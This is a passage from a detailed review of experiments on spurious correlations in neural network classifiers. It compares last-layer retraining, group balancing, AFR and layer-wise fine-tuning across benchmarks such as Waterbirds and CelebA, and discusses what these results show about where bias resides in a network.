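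DFR's final accuracy also depends surprisingly little on how well the original network performs. Kirichenko and colleagues trained Waterbirds networks with eight combinations of settings, and their worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before retraining and from 88.0% to 93.1% afterwards. The network that started at 24.1% finished at 88.0%. Low accuracy with the original head is evidently a poor guide to the quality of the network's features.

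### What the feature extractor had already learned

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Waterbirds networks on birds against a plain grey background, without retraining the heads, to check more directly whether the networks had learned to recognise birds.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, original test images | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds balanced | 91.9% | 94.7% |
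| 95% on the usual background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% on the usual background | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The third network was trained without any images of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, yet it recognised birds about as well as the first on images without misleading backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, training a network to classify the background, with the bird as the misleading cue. When bird and background were perfectly correlated in training, worst-group accuracy was 36.1% on the original images and 92.7% with the birds removed. This network relied on the bird, so networks apparently don't inherently favour backgrounds.

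These networks could have learned the core feature either from standard training on the biased data or from ImageNet pretraining, since ImageNet contains many photographs of birds. To separate the two sources, Kirichenko and colleagues fitted new heads to three kinds of feature extractor. The table gives the resulting worst-group accuracy.

| What the feature extractor trained on | Waterbirds | CelebA |
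|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| The biased dataset only | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet, then the biased dataset | 92.9% | 88.3% |

On Waterbirds, the network had most of the useful information from pretraining, before it saw any of the biased data, and the training set is too small for it to learn that information from scratch. CelebA is better evidence for the claim. Without any pretraining, the network's worst-group accuracy was 39.8% with its original head and 85.0% with a new one. So the network did learn to represent hair colour from photographs in which hair colour and gender were correlated, even though its original head relied on gender.

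In a more extreme case, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a language model on CivilComments using only toxic comments that mention an identity and harmless comments that don't. Its worst-group accuracy was 8.4%. A new head raised this to 66.5%, less than four points below the accuracy of a model trained on all the groups. But the language model had already been pretrained on general text, and much of what the new head used may have come from that.

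### Images with two halves

The Dominoes experiments avoid the pretraining problem by starting from random weights. Each image has a handwritten zero or one in its top half, an easy but misleading cue. The bottom half, which determines the label and is harder to recognize, shows a seven or a nine, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, depending on the version. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on each version, with the top half matching the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images.

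When the match was perfect, worst-group accuracy was 0% in all three versions because the networks relied only on the top digit. Blanking out the top half, as was done with the grey backgrounds, isn't a reliable test here. A one has fewer white pixels than a zero, so a blank area looks more like a one, and the network can treat it as one. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore fitted a logistic regression to the frozen features, using group-balanced images, and measured how well it could classify the bottom half.

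At 95% and 99%, it did almost as well as a network trained and tested without the misleading digit. At 100%, it still worked for sevens and nines and for clothing, but failed for cars and trucks.

The test in the first section, which put a new head on a network trained only on zeros and ones, was a control for how much of this comes from training on the biased images. The control reached 92.1% on clothing, 92.5% on sevens and nines, and 61.4% on cars and trucks. The networks trained on both halves did better than this control in every version at 95% and 99%. At 100%, the only clear improvement was on sevens and nines, where the new head reached 99%.

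So the clothing result at 100% doesn't show that the network learned anything about clothes, because features for telling zeros from ones happen to be good enough for telling coats from dresses. Telling cars from trucks requires different features. If the digit predicts every training label, the network can reach a very low loss without learning those features, and the new head then has little useful information about cars and trucks.

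### How frozen features get worse as the bias gets stronger

The five-colour version of Colored MNIST shows the decline in smaller steps. The network is a small convolutional one without pretraining.

| Share of training images with the usual colour | Original head, worst group | New head, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
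| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

A network trained on images with no link between digit and colour reached 94.5% accuracy. Up to a share of 95%, a biased network with a retrained head comes within three points of that. At 99.5% it falls 14 points short. At 100%, retraining the head raises accuracy from 0% to 77.3%, which is still 17 points short. The small dataset used to fit the head could explain a constant shortfall but not one that grows with the strength of the bias, so the bias must be affecting the features as well.

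### Backgrounds and textures in ImageNet networks

Waterbirds and Dominoes are artificial, so Kirichenko and colleagues also tried DFR on two known biases of ordinary ImageNet classifiers. The first is reliance on backgrounds. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fitted heads for nine broad classes of object. A head fitted to ordinary photographs correctly classified 92% of objects on a black background but only 86% on randomly chosen backgrounds. They also fitted a head to images with random backgrounds. Across seven changes of background, 92.4% of its predictions stayed the same, compared with 87.5% for the first head.

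How much the network still relied on the background is less clear. Kirichenko and colleagues report that the share of images for which the network named the background's class instead of the object's fell from 14.8% to 11.2%. If these figures are as described, most of the reliance remained. But 14.8% is slightly too high, because a classifier with 86% accuracy makes mistakes on only 14% of images. The count may include images whose object and background happen to belong to the same class. With nine classes, that would be about 11.1% of images, and the drop to 11.2% would mean that the new head had almost stopped following the background.

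The second habit is relying on texture more than shape. Researchers measure it with images whose shape and texture conflict, such as the outline of one object filled with the texture of another. "Shape bias" is the share of decisions that follow the shape, so a higher value is better here. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a new last layer on Stylized ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which style transfer has removed the original textures.

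| ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | 21.4% | 76.0% |
| Same network, new head fitted to stylised images | 34.0% | 65.1% |
| Same network, new head fitted to both kinds of image | 30.6% | 74.5% |
| Whole network trained on both kinds of image | 34.7% | 74.6% |
| Whole network trained on stylised images only | 81.4% | 60.3% |

The new head achieved about a fifth of the increase that came from training the whole network on stylised images. The frozen features contain some information about shape, but apparently not enough that a linear head can use. Among these experiments, this is the clearest case of a bias that a new head can't fix. I would give little weight to the 81.4% shape bias, though, because that network classifies ordinary photographs poorly. Training the whole network on both kinds of image gave a shape bias of only 34.7%,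 barely more than a new head achieved after minutes of training on one graphics processor.

### Better features or a better head

Group DRO can change every layer, so it might succeed by learning better features or just a better head. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested this by taking networks trained in different ways and replacing their heads with new ones fitted by DFR. If Group DRO had learned better core features, its advantage should have remained after the heads were replaced.

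Izmailov and colleagues compared standard training with Group DRO and two simpler methods that give more weight to examples from small groups or small classes. Across six datasets, none of these methods beat standard training by more than one or two points once the last layer of each network was retrained. On Waterbirds, standard training gave a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% before retraining and 91.1% after, while Group DRO gave 90.6% before and 90.0% after.

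Pretraining could again be hiding differences, because all of these networks began with good general features. Izmailov and colleagues anticipated this objection and included satellite photographs and chest X-rays, which look nothing like ImageNet images, and the results were similar. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because those networks also started from ImageNet weights.

They conclude that special training mostly improves how the head weights the features. I think the experiment supports a slightly weaker claim, that Group DRO does not make core features much easier to read. It doesn't show whether Group DRO reduced the influence of the background in the head or just before it. Suppose Group DRO leaves the head alone and shrinks the background feature inside the extractor to a quarter of its size, as in one of the repairs in the first section. DFR rescales every feature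 before fitting the new head, so it would erase this difference, and the two networks would score the same.

Izmailov and colleagues found that the quality of the features depended heavily on network design and pretraining, and less on the training method. Networks with higher ordinary accuracy also tended to have higher worst-group accuracy after DFR. With ConvNeXt, a newer pretrained image network, standard training and a new head were enough to reach worst-group accuracy of 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA.

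### When almost no balanced data exist

Last-layer retraining did much worse in a recent independent test. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five correction methods on small, heavily biased image datasets. Most had 800 training images, with eight in each minority group, and 200 validation images, with two in each minority group. The networks were ResNet-18s with no pretraining.

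In the synthetic Squares dataset, the label depends on the brightness of a small square, and the misleading cue is the brightness of the background. In Smiling, the cue is the opacity of a watermark on a celebrity photograph. Blond is the familiar hair-colour task, and the last two datasets contain medical images. In the symmetric versions, the cue matches the label for 98% of the examples in each class. In the asymmetric versions, it matches for 98% of one class and 50% of the other. The table shows the study's main measure, accuracy averaged equally over the four groups.

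| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 94.5% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 73.9% | 77.1% | 91.5% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 79.6% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | 58.2% | 64.0% | 86.6% |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 79.1% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | 76.9% | 77.2% | 87.2% |
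| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 78.7% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 75.4% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 83.9% |

The other two methods look for a direction in the network's internal numbers that corresponds to the misleading cue, then remove it or penalise the network for responding to it. With these two methods included in the ranking, DFR came last on five of the nine datasets, first on one and second on another.

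This test was hard for DFR and did not quite follow the original procedure. To give every method the same data, Delzer and Bender corrected the head using training images, usually 32 of them. The networks had already memorised most of these images, so the loss was close to zero before the correction began. Delzer and Bender also fine-tuned the existing head by gradient descent, with no penalty on the weights, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues discard the head and fit a new one. When the loss is already that low, gradient descent barely changes the existing head. Follicles was an exception, and its result is consistent with this explanation. It supplied 372 images, the network classified only 81.6% of them correctly before the correction, and DFR gained ten points.

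Delzer and Bender suggest another reason for the poor results on Squares, which is that simple cues such as brightness may be easier to separate in earlier layers, so changing the last layer may not be enough. But their own best method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), fine-tunes only the last layer, which counts against this explanation. CFKD uses a generative model to alter each image until the biased network changes its answer. A teacher then checks whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the altered image to the training set with its original label before fine-tuning.

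On symmetric Squares, DFR and CFKD started from the same network and changed only its head, but DFR reached 52.1% and CFKD reached 94.5%. The frozen features must have been good enough, and DFR lacked suitable data. CFKD had a large advantage because its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on unbiased data. This makes the comparison between the methods unfair, but it doesn't weaken the evidence about the features.

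### Rankings against newer methods

Newer methods report somewhat higher scores, although comparing them across papers is risky. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, train the whole network with an extra penalty when the head lines up with differences between backgrounds instead of differences between classes. They report worst-group accuracies of 91.2% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA, compared with DFR's original 92.9% and 88.3%. Gaps of two or three points between methods mean very little, however, because the Waterbirds score for Group DRO alone differs by almost 13 points between papers, from 78.6% in Park and colleagues' table to 91.4% in Kirichenko and colleagues' results.

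Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, use last-layer retraining to help choose which version of a network to keep. Training normally saves several versions, and researchers often keep the one with the best worst-group accuracy. Wang and colleagues point out that this can discard the version with the best features, because its original head may be poor. They freeze each saved version and fit a group-balanced head to it before choosing. Their average worst-group accuracy is 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for earlier methods with the same access to group labels. This gain can't be attributed to choosing after retraining alone, because the earlier figures come from other papers and ProME also changes how the feature extractor trains.

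## Experiments that change the data used for retraining

DFR retrains the last layer on group-balanced data that was not used to train the network, so its improvement could come from the choice of layer or from the data. Several experiments retrain the same layer on different data.

### Gains from data that are still imbalanced

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, asked how balanced the data need to be. Their simplest method, class-balanced last-layer retraining, balances the classes but not the groups, so it needs no group labels. They balance the classes by upsampling, which means picking a class at random and then an example from it. On CelebA, half of the retraining examples then show blond people, but nearly all of those people are still women.

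The table gives worst-group accuracy. The new heads use half of each benchmark's validation set, and the network in the first row trains on the training and held-out data combined.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, classes balanced | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| New head, no balancing | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| New head, classes balanced | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
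| New head, groups balanced (DFR) | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

The methods in the last three rows all retrain the same layer, but their results on CelebA range from 41.9% to 87.0%. A new head trained without balancing the data does better than the first row only on Waterbirds, where the validation set already has each kind of bird split evenly between the two backgrounds.

Retraining with only a few minority examples can give much of the benefit of group-balanced data. LaBonte and colleagues started with a balanced set and replaced some of the worst group with other examples of the same class. On CelebA, the balanced set has 92 people in each group, and keeping a quarter of the blond men leaves 23 of them alongside 161 blond women. Averaged over the four datasets, keeping a quarter of the worst-group examples gave 67% of the balanced set's improvement over standard training. However,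 even the reduced CelebA set is better balanced than the training data, since men make up 12.5% of its blond people, compared with 5.7% in training.

LaBonte and colleagues got their most puzzling result by splitting a dataset at random. They trained the whole network on 95% of it and a new head on the other 5%, balancing classes both times. A random split gives both parts roughly the same group imbalance, so one would not expect the new head to rely less on the misleading cue. But worst-group accuracy was up to 17 points higher than when they trained the whole network on all the data with balanced classes. The split helped on every dataset except MultiNLI, and it needed no extra data or labels. They called this a "free lunch" and did not explain its cause.

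### Collapsed features as an explanation

Hill and colleagues first suspected neural collapse, in which the features of the training examples in each class shrink towards the average for that class. On CelebA, the average for blond people mostly reflects women. A head trained on collapsed features would learn to separate the class averages and could misclassify a new photograph of a blond man. Features of unseen examples don't collapse like this, so a head trained on held-out data would learn how the groups really differ.

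The hypothesis also had to include a reason why the new head would use those differences well. When a linear classifier can separate the classes, gradient descent on the logistic loss slowly moves its decision boundary towards the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest examples. Hill and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, under certain conditions, the worst-group accuracy of this boundary approaches the best possible as the amount of data grows.

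To measure collapse, they used

NC₁ = (1/C) tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺),

where C is the number of classes, Σ_W is the covariance of the features around their class averages, and Σ_B is the covariance of the class averages around the overall average. The trace, tr, adds up the diagonal of a matrix, and the superscript + marks a pseudo-inverse, which exists even when an ordinary inverse doesn't. NC₁ approaches zero as each class becomes tightly packed compared with the distance between classes. Storing the two matrices for a ResNet-50 would take about 150 gigabytes, so Hill and colleagues estimated the trace by averaging zᵀΣ_WΣ_B⁺z over a few random vectors z. This takes about two megabytes.

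On all four benchmarks, NC₁ fell in the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then stayed roughly level. It did not approach zero even after more than three times the usual training. Its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other, so they did not show the sharp difference the hypothesis requires.

Hill and colleagues seem to have measured ResNet-50's features at 49 positions in the image, before the network averages them into the 2,048 numbers that the head takes as input. They list 100,352 features, which is 2,048 × 7 × 7. Averaging removes variation in where the bird is, so the head's inputs could be more tightly packed than the features they measured.

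The experiments did not support the margin half of the hypothesis either. The new head had not reached the maximum-margin solution even after ten times the usual number of training steps, so that solution probably does not explain its accuracy. A group's smallest margin on the held-out data also did not predict its test accuracy well. The correlations were close to zero on CivilComments and no higher than 0.53 on the other datasets, though each dataset had only three training runs.

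### Matching the balance of the two datasets

Hill and colleagues then tested whether a new head helps simply because its data are better balanced. They varied the group ratio, which is the size of the minority group divided by the size of the majority group within each class. They set it separately for the training data and the held-out data, using five values from 0.05 to 1, and kept the classes equal and the total amount of data constant. For comparison, they trained whole networks on all the data, including the share otherwise held out for the head.

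A new head clearly improved on standard training only when the held-out data had a higher group ratio than the training data. It gave no real gain when the ratios were equal, and did worse than standard training when the held-out ratio was lower. The pattern was the same on Waterbirds and CelebA when a Swin-Tiny, a transformer of similar size, replaced the ResNet-50. It also held for the benchmarks' ordinary group sizes. With no class balancing at either stage, the new head was either worse than standard training or within one standard deviation of it on all four datasets.

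Accuracy after retraining also correlated with the accuracy of the fully trained networks. After Hill and colleagues matched the amount and balance of the data, the average correlation was 0.93 on Waterbirds and above 0.99 on CivilComments, but only 0.80 on MultiNLI and 0.74 on CelebA. They take this as evidence that two-stage training has no special tendency to remove bias.

The correlation supports that conclusion less strongly than the direct comparison of accuracies does, because two methods can correlate perfectly even if one is always ten points worse. Hill and colleagues also list a separate coefficient for each held-out ratio, so each coefficient appears to show what happens as the balance of the *training* data changes. If so, a high value means that networks trained on better-balanced data remain more accurate even after they all get new heads fitted to equally balanced data, and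 that advantage must come from the features. So although the balance of the head's data matters a great deal, the balance of the data used to learn the features matters too, as the Colored MNIST results in the previous section also suggest.

Groups of equal size are not always best. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues attribute this to the dataset needing more examples from its majority groups.

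### Why the lunch looked free

If equal imbalance gives no gain, the 95/5 split should not have worked. Hill and colleagues argue that it worked because the network it had to beat was unusually poor. Their evidence comes partly from LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, which compared three ways to balance classes while training a whole network:

- Subsetting discards examples from the larger classes until all classes are the same size.
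- Upsampling draws examples from the smaller classes more often.
- Upweighting multiplies the loss on the smaller classes.

On CelebA and CivilComments, upsampling and upweighting caused worst-group accuracy to collapse during long training runs, until it was no better than without balancing. The 2024 paper attributes this to overfitting. On CelebA, the network trains repeatedly on images of the same few blond men, and it has enough weights to memorise them. Stopping early appears to prevent the collapse, but only with careful tuning.

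Subsetting works well on CelebA because it keeps every blond man and discards only dark-haired people. It does harm on Waterbirds because the larger class, landbirds, also contains a small group, landbirds on water. Cutting the landbirds by a factor of 3.31 leaves only about 56 of the 184 in that group. A compromise, discarding part of the larger class and upsampling the rest, gave the best results on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

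The 2023 experiments used upsampling to train the whole network. On CivilComments that network reached 61.4%, so a class-balanced head at 80.4% looked like a gain of 19 points. Training the whole network with the compromise method reached 77.6%, which would reduce the gain to about three points. The comparison is rough because the two papers trained their networks differently, but most of the apparent benefit probably came from the weak baseline.

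Hill and colleagues checked this by combining different balancing methods at the two stages. Retraining the head with class-balanced data usually brought a badly balanced network up to the level of the best class-balanced network, but no further. Three combinations beat every fully trained network by at least one standard deviation, but with dozens of combinations and three runs of each, a few such results could be due to chance. Retraining the head is still useful because an owner can fix poor class balancing without training the whole network again.

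For Waterbirds, Hill and colleagues point instead to the validation set, where the backgrounds are already balanced within each class. This explains the 92.6% in the table above, but it may not explain the result for the 95/5 split, which LaBonte and colleagues tried both with and without the validation images. They report a gain on Waterbirds but don't say that it depended on those images. If the gain also appeared with training images alone, the new head learned from only about three images of waterbirds on land, and the cause of the gain remains unclear.

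### Balancing groups without group labels

Class balancing also changes the group sizes. On CelebA, it raises blond men from 0.9% to 2.9% of the data. But it doesn't weaken the link between hair color and gender. Men are still 5.7% of the blond people, and the odds of being blond are about 15 times as high for women as for men before and after balancing.

In a logistic regression whose form fits the data exactly, reweighting the classes changes only the constant b, not the feature weights. The new head predicts "blond" more often for everyone, so it classifies more blond men correctly, but it relies on gender as much as before. Real heads don't fit exactly, so their feature weights may change as well. Even so, better worst-group accuracy after class balancing is not evidence that a head has stopped using gender.

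Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR), from Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, goes further by using the network's own mistakes to find minority examples. It trains the whole network on 80% of the training data and runs it on the other 20%. Each held-out example i then gets the weight

μᵢ = β(yᵢ) exp(−γ p̂ᵢ) / Σⱼ β(yⱼ) exp(−γ p̂ⱼ),

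where p̂ᵢ is the probability that the network gave to the correct class, and β(yᵢ) is one divided by the number of held-out examples in that class. The number γ sets how strongly AFR favours mistakes. If γ is 4.4, an image whose correct class got a probability of 0.1 counts about 34 times as much as one from the same class that got 0.9. If γ is zero, only the class weights remain, and AFR becomes class-balanced retraining.

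AFR computes these weights once and then minimises

Σᵢ μᵢ ℓᵢ + λ ‖φ − φ̂‖²,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, φ holds the new weights of the head and φ̂ the original ones. The second term keeps the head from moving too far to suit a few difficult examples.

On Waterbirds, a γ of 4.4 gives the four groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, even though the smallest group is about 1% of the training data. A network trained in the standard way tends to fail on waterbirds on land, so giving more weight to its mistakes also gives more weight to that group. Compared with standard training, AFR raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 90.4% on Waterbirds, from 47.2% to 82.0% on CelebA, from 67.9% to 73.4% on MultiNLI and from 57.4% to 68.7% on CivilComments. Qiu and colleagues still use group labels to choose γ and λ, though on Waterbirds five labelled examples were nearly enough.

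On CelebA, no value of γ balances the groups, because the network also makes many mistakes on blond women, who far outnumber blond men. Qiu and colleagues trained a separate neural network to find the best possible weights from the predictions and class labels, but those weights couldn't balance the groups either. When they used the true group labels to set the weights, worst-group accuracy rose by about four points, to 86%. The frozen features and the held-out images were the same, so the gain came entirely from the weights.

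The results of retraining evidently depend on which members of a group the head sees, as well as how many. LaBonte and colleagues (in the 2023 paper) also fine-tuned the head on small sets of selected examples. Choosing examples that the network got wrong raised the share of the worst group, but reached only 62.7% on CivilComments, compared with 80.5% for examples chosen at random. Mistakes include mislabelled and very hard examples, which a head may be unable to learn from fixed features. Choosing examples on which the final network disagreed with an earlier version of itself worked better than choosing mistakes, reaching 79.1% on CivilComments and 83.9% on CelebA.

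### Examples the network has already seen

*Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation* (Menon, Rawat and Kumar, 2021) retrained only the classifier of a trained network, using a subset of the training data with fewer examples from the dominant groups.

Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, compared retraining the head on examples the network had already trained on with retraining it on unseen examples. They used Group DRO in both cases. In the last row, the feature extractor trains on 70% of the data and the head on the remaining 30%.

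| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.8% | 44.4% | 66.0% | 63.2% |
| Head retrained on the same examples | 75.2% | 69.2% | 67.9% | 67.6% |
| Head retrained on unseen examples | 89.6% | 90.6% | 77.9% | 68.6% |

Retraining on unseen examples gave much better results on three of the four datasets, even though the head had fewer group labels to learn from and the feature extractor had less data. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to memorisation. Memorised examples have almost no loss to correct, as in Delzer and Bender's test of DFR, and their features may differ from those of new examples from the same group. Balancing the groups can't fix either problem, because it changes how much each example counts but not its features.

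### Keeping the data the same and changing the layers

All of these experiments show that the data matter, but the choice of layer can matter too. Nguyen and colleagues also applied Group DRO to the same unseen 30% of the data, updating either the head alone or the whole network. Updating the head alone reached 90.2% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA, while updating the whole network reached 79.8% and 78.3%. The gap was three points on MultiNLI and zero on CivilComments. The whole network probably overfitted, since 30% of the Waterbirds training set contains only about 17 waterbirds on land. A smaller update can therefore work better because it needs less data, wherever the bias arose.

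This makes it hard to infer where the bias is located from the success of a new head. Menon and colleagues concluded that, in some settings, a network's bias against rare groups can be confined to its classification layer. But the original head may have been a reasonable fit to its skewed training data. The bias returned when LaBonte and colleagues fitted a new head to CelebA without balancing. That head reached 41.9%, close to the 46.9% of the original heads in the experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues.

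An experiment that replaces the head and rebalances the data therefore measures the combined effect of both changes. To separate their effects, researchers would need to refit the head on skewed data, refit it on balanced data, and update other layers on both. Even this would only show which changes repair the output. Menon and colleagues also left every weight unchanged and used a different cut-off score for each group, such as a lower one for classifying a man as blond. This was competitive with methods that change the training.

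## Experiments that compare updates at different depths

Most of the experiments so far changed the head and the data together. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) kept the images the same and tuned one block of neighbouring layers at a time, freezing the rest. They compared each result with tuning the whole network. Their experiment tests where in the network to update, while the FMD comparison tested how many layers to update, since it started at the output and added layers.

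### Tuning one block at a time

Lee and colleagues trained each network on a large source dataset, then fine-tuned it on a small target dataset that differed from the source in a known way. For Waterbirds and CelebA, the source is the usual biased training set and the target has equal numbers of examples from each of the four groups. The network for both datasets was a ResNet-50, which has four blocks and a head. The table gives accuracy on the target data, with standard errors over three runs in parentheses.

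| Dataset | What changes in the target data | Best part to tune | Tuning only that part | Tuning everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Blur, noise and other corruption | First block | 82.8% (0.6) | 79.9% (0.7) |
| ImageNet-C | Blur, noise and other corruption | First block | 51.6% (0.1) | 50.7% (0.1) |
| Living-17 | New kinds of animal in each class | Middle block | 93.2% (0.3) | 92.8% (0.7) |
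| Entity-30 | New kinds of object in each class | Middle block | 81.2% (0.6) | 79.3% (0.6) |
| CIFAR-Flip | Class labels in reverse order | Last layer | 93.8% (0.1) | 85.9% (0.4) |
| Waterbirds | No link between bird and background | Last layer | 89.9% (1.2) | 88.0% (1.2) |
| CelebA | No link between hair colour and gender | Last layer | 86.2% (0.8) | 82.2% (1.3) |

In CIFAR-Flip, the pictures in each of the ten classes stay the same but the labels are reversed, so class 0 becomes class 9 and class 1 becomes class 8. A network that already recognises the pictures only needs to reorder the ten sets of weights in its last layer. Blur, by contrast, changes the input to the first layers. If those layers learn to compensate, the later layers can stay as they were.

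Lee and colleagues put spurious correlations in the same category as reversed labels. Birds and backgrounds look the same in the source and target data, but the background's ability to predict the bird changes. The features are still useful, so the head needs to weight them differently. This explanation fits the results of DFR, though it assumes that the features are good enough. The Dominoes experiments with cars and trucks showed that this assumption can fail when the misleading cue predicts every training label.

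### How strong the bias results are

The last layer's advantage on Waterbirds is 1.9 points. Each figure has a standard error of 1.2, so the standard error of the difference is about 1.7, and the two methods could easily be equally good. On CelebA the advantage is 4.0 points with a standard error of about 1.5, which is better evidence but still comes from three runs. The comparison also slightly favours single blocks, because Lee and colleagues tried all five parts of the network and picked the best using held-out target data.

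It is also unclear what the accuracy figures measure. Lee and colleagues describe them as average accuracy on the target data, but they report only 31.7% on Waterbirds and 27.8% on CelebA before fine-tuning. A network that classified only the two common groups correctly would average about 50% on four groups of equal size. The figures from before fine-tuning are therefore probably worst-group accuracies, and those from after it may be too.

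The target sets had only 100 images from each group. Tuning the whole network on 400 images risks overfitting, which could explain the difference regardless of where the bias is. Lee and colleagues say that freezing layers helps because target data are limited, and that larger updates should do better when data are plentiful. On CIFAR-10-C, the advantage of tuning only the first block over tuning the whole network shrank as they added target images.

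### Noise in a known place

Nobody knows in advance where a trained network's bias is, so a successful repair can't be checked against the right answer. Lee and colleagues created a version of the problem with a known answer by adding random noise to the weights of one part of a ResNet-26 trained on CIFAR-10. The network has three blocks and a head, and they tuned each part in turn. The columns of the table show which part had the noise, and the rows show which part they tuned.

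| Part tuned | Noise in first block | Noise in second block | Noise in third block | Noise in last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 92.5% | 27.7% | 27.2% | 37.4% |
| Second block | 68.8% | 92.6% | 46.6% | 61.0% |
| Third block | 48.0% | 59.7% | 92.1% | 92.0% |
| Last layer | 33.7% | 34.8% | 62.0% | 91.8% |
| Everything | 87.8% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 91.3% |

When the noise was in one of the three blocks, tuning that block worked best, although tuning the whole network was about as good for the third block. Tuning the last layer couldn't repair noise in the first block and reached only 33.7%. When the noise was in the last layer, tuning that layer gave 91.8% and tuning the third block gave 92.0%, a difference well within the standard errors of about half a point.

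If tuning the third block repairs a network, the damage could have been in the third block or in the head. The head multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, so the third block can compensate for a noisy head by learning to supply inputs that give the right totals under those weights. The two-feature network in the first section worked the same way when an earlier layer shrank the background feature and the head stayed unchanged.

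In the last-layer row, tuning fully repaired the network only when the last layer was damaged. This does not establish that a bias is in the head whenever a new head removes it, because the result depends on noise destroying information. When the noise is in an early block, later layers receive a scrambled version of the picture, and no choice of weights in the head can recover what is missing.

Learning a bias doesn't necessarily destroy information. If training on biased photographs only makes an early layer respond more strongly to water, the network's information about the bird is as easy to read as before, and a new head can repair the network even though the change happened in an early layer. Training one chosen block on biased data with the others frozen, and then trying each repair, would imitate learned bias more closely than adding noise does.

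### Choosing layers by their gradients

Trying every block takes as many fine-tuning runs as there are blocks. Lee and colleagues therefore tested rules that choose the layers in a single run. The more successful one, Auto-RGN, uses the relative gradient norm

RGN = ‖g‖ / ‖θ‖,

where θ holds a layer's weights, g is the gradient of the target loss with respect to those weights, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. (Auto-RGN treats the constants that a layer adds as a separate set.) A high value means that the loss pushes hard on the weights compared with their present size. At the start of each epoch, Auto-RGN rescales these ratios to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplies each layer's learning rate by its ratio. A layer with a rescaled ratio of 0.1 then learns at a tenth of the normal speed.

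The damaged block had the highest ratios, and accuracy after fine-tuning with this rule was between 92.0% and 92.8% wherever the noise was. Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network was least accurate when the noise was in the first block, at 87.8%, and Auto-RGN raised this to 92.0%.

Auto-RGN gave no benefit on the bias datasets. It reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 82.2% on CelebA, the same as tuning all layers at the normal rate. On both datasets, a second rule, which freezes layers whose gradients vary too much between examples, did worse than tuning all layers. Tuning only the last layer reached 86.2% on CelebA, so a better choice of layers could have improved the result there, but neither gradient-based rule did.

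Pasichnyk (2026), in *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule*, tested a similar rule more thoroughly, though for ordinary mistakes instead of bias. He divided a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 into seven groups of layers. An earlier version of the paper had claimed that the size of the gradients on misclassified images identifies which groups to retrain. To test this, Pasichnyk tried retraining each of the 35 possible combinations of three groups. The three groups selected by gradient size ranked eleventh, no better than expected from a random choice.

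| Choice of three groups | Rank out of 35 | Net change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution, first normalisation layer, third block | 1 | +18 |
| Largest gradients: first convolution, second and third blocks | 11 | +7 |
| First block, fourth block, last layer | 35 | −20 |

Gradient size did give some indication of which combinations would work. Combinations that included the group with the largest gradient fixed 6.2 errors on average, while combinations without it added 1.4, and the groups with small gradients appeared in the most harmful combinations. But the first normalisation layer, which ranked sixth of seven by gradient size, was in all three of the best combinations. The network began with 453 errors on 10,000 test images, and the best and worst combinations differed by only about 0.4 percentage points. One combination fixed 22 errors in an earlier experiment and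 only 9 in this one, so another set of runs could give a different order. The ranking is less useful than the method of checking whether a rule for choosing layers beats a random choice, as it should.

### Searching one layer at a time for a fairer network

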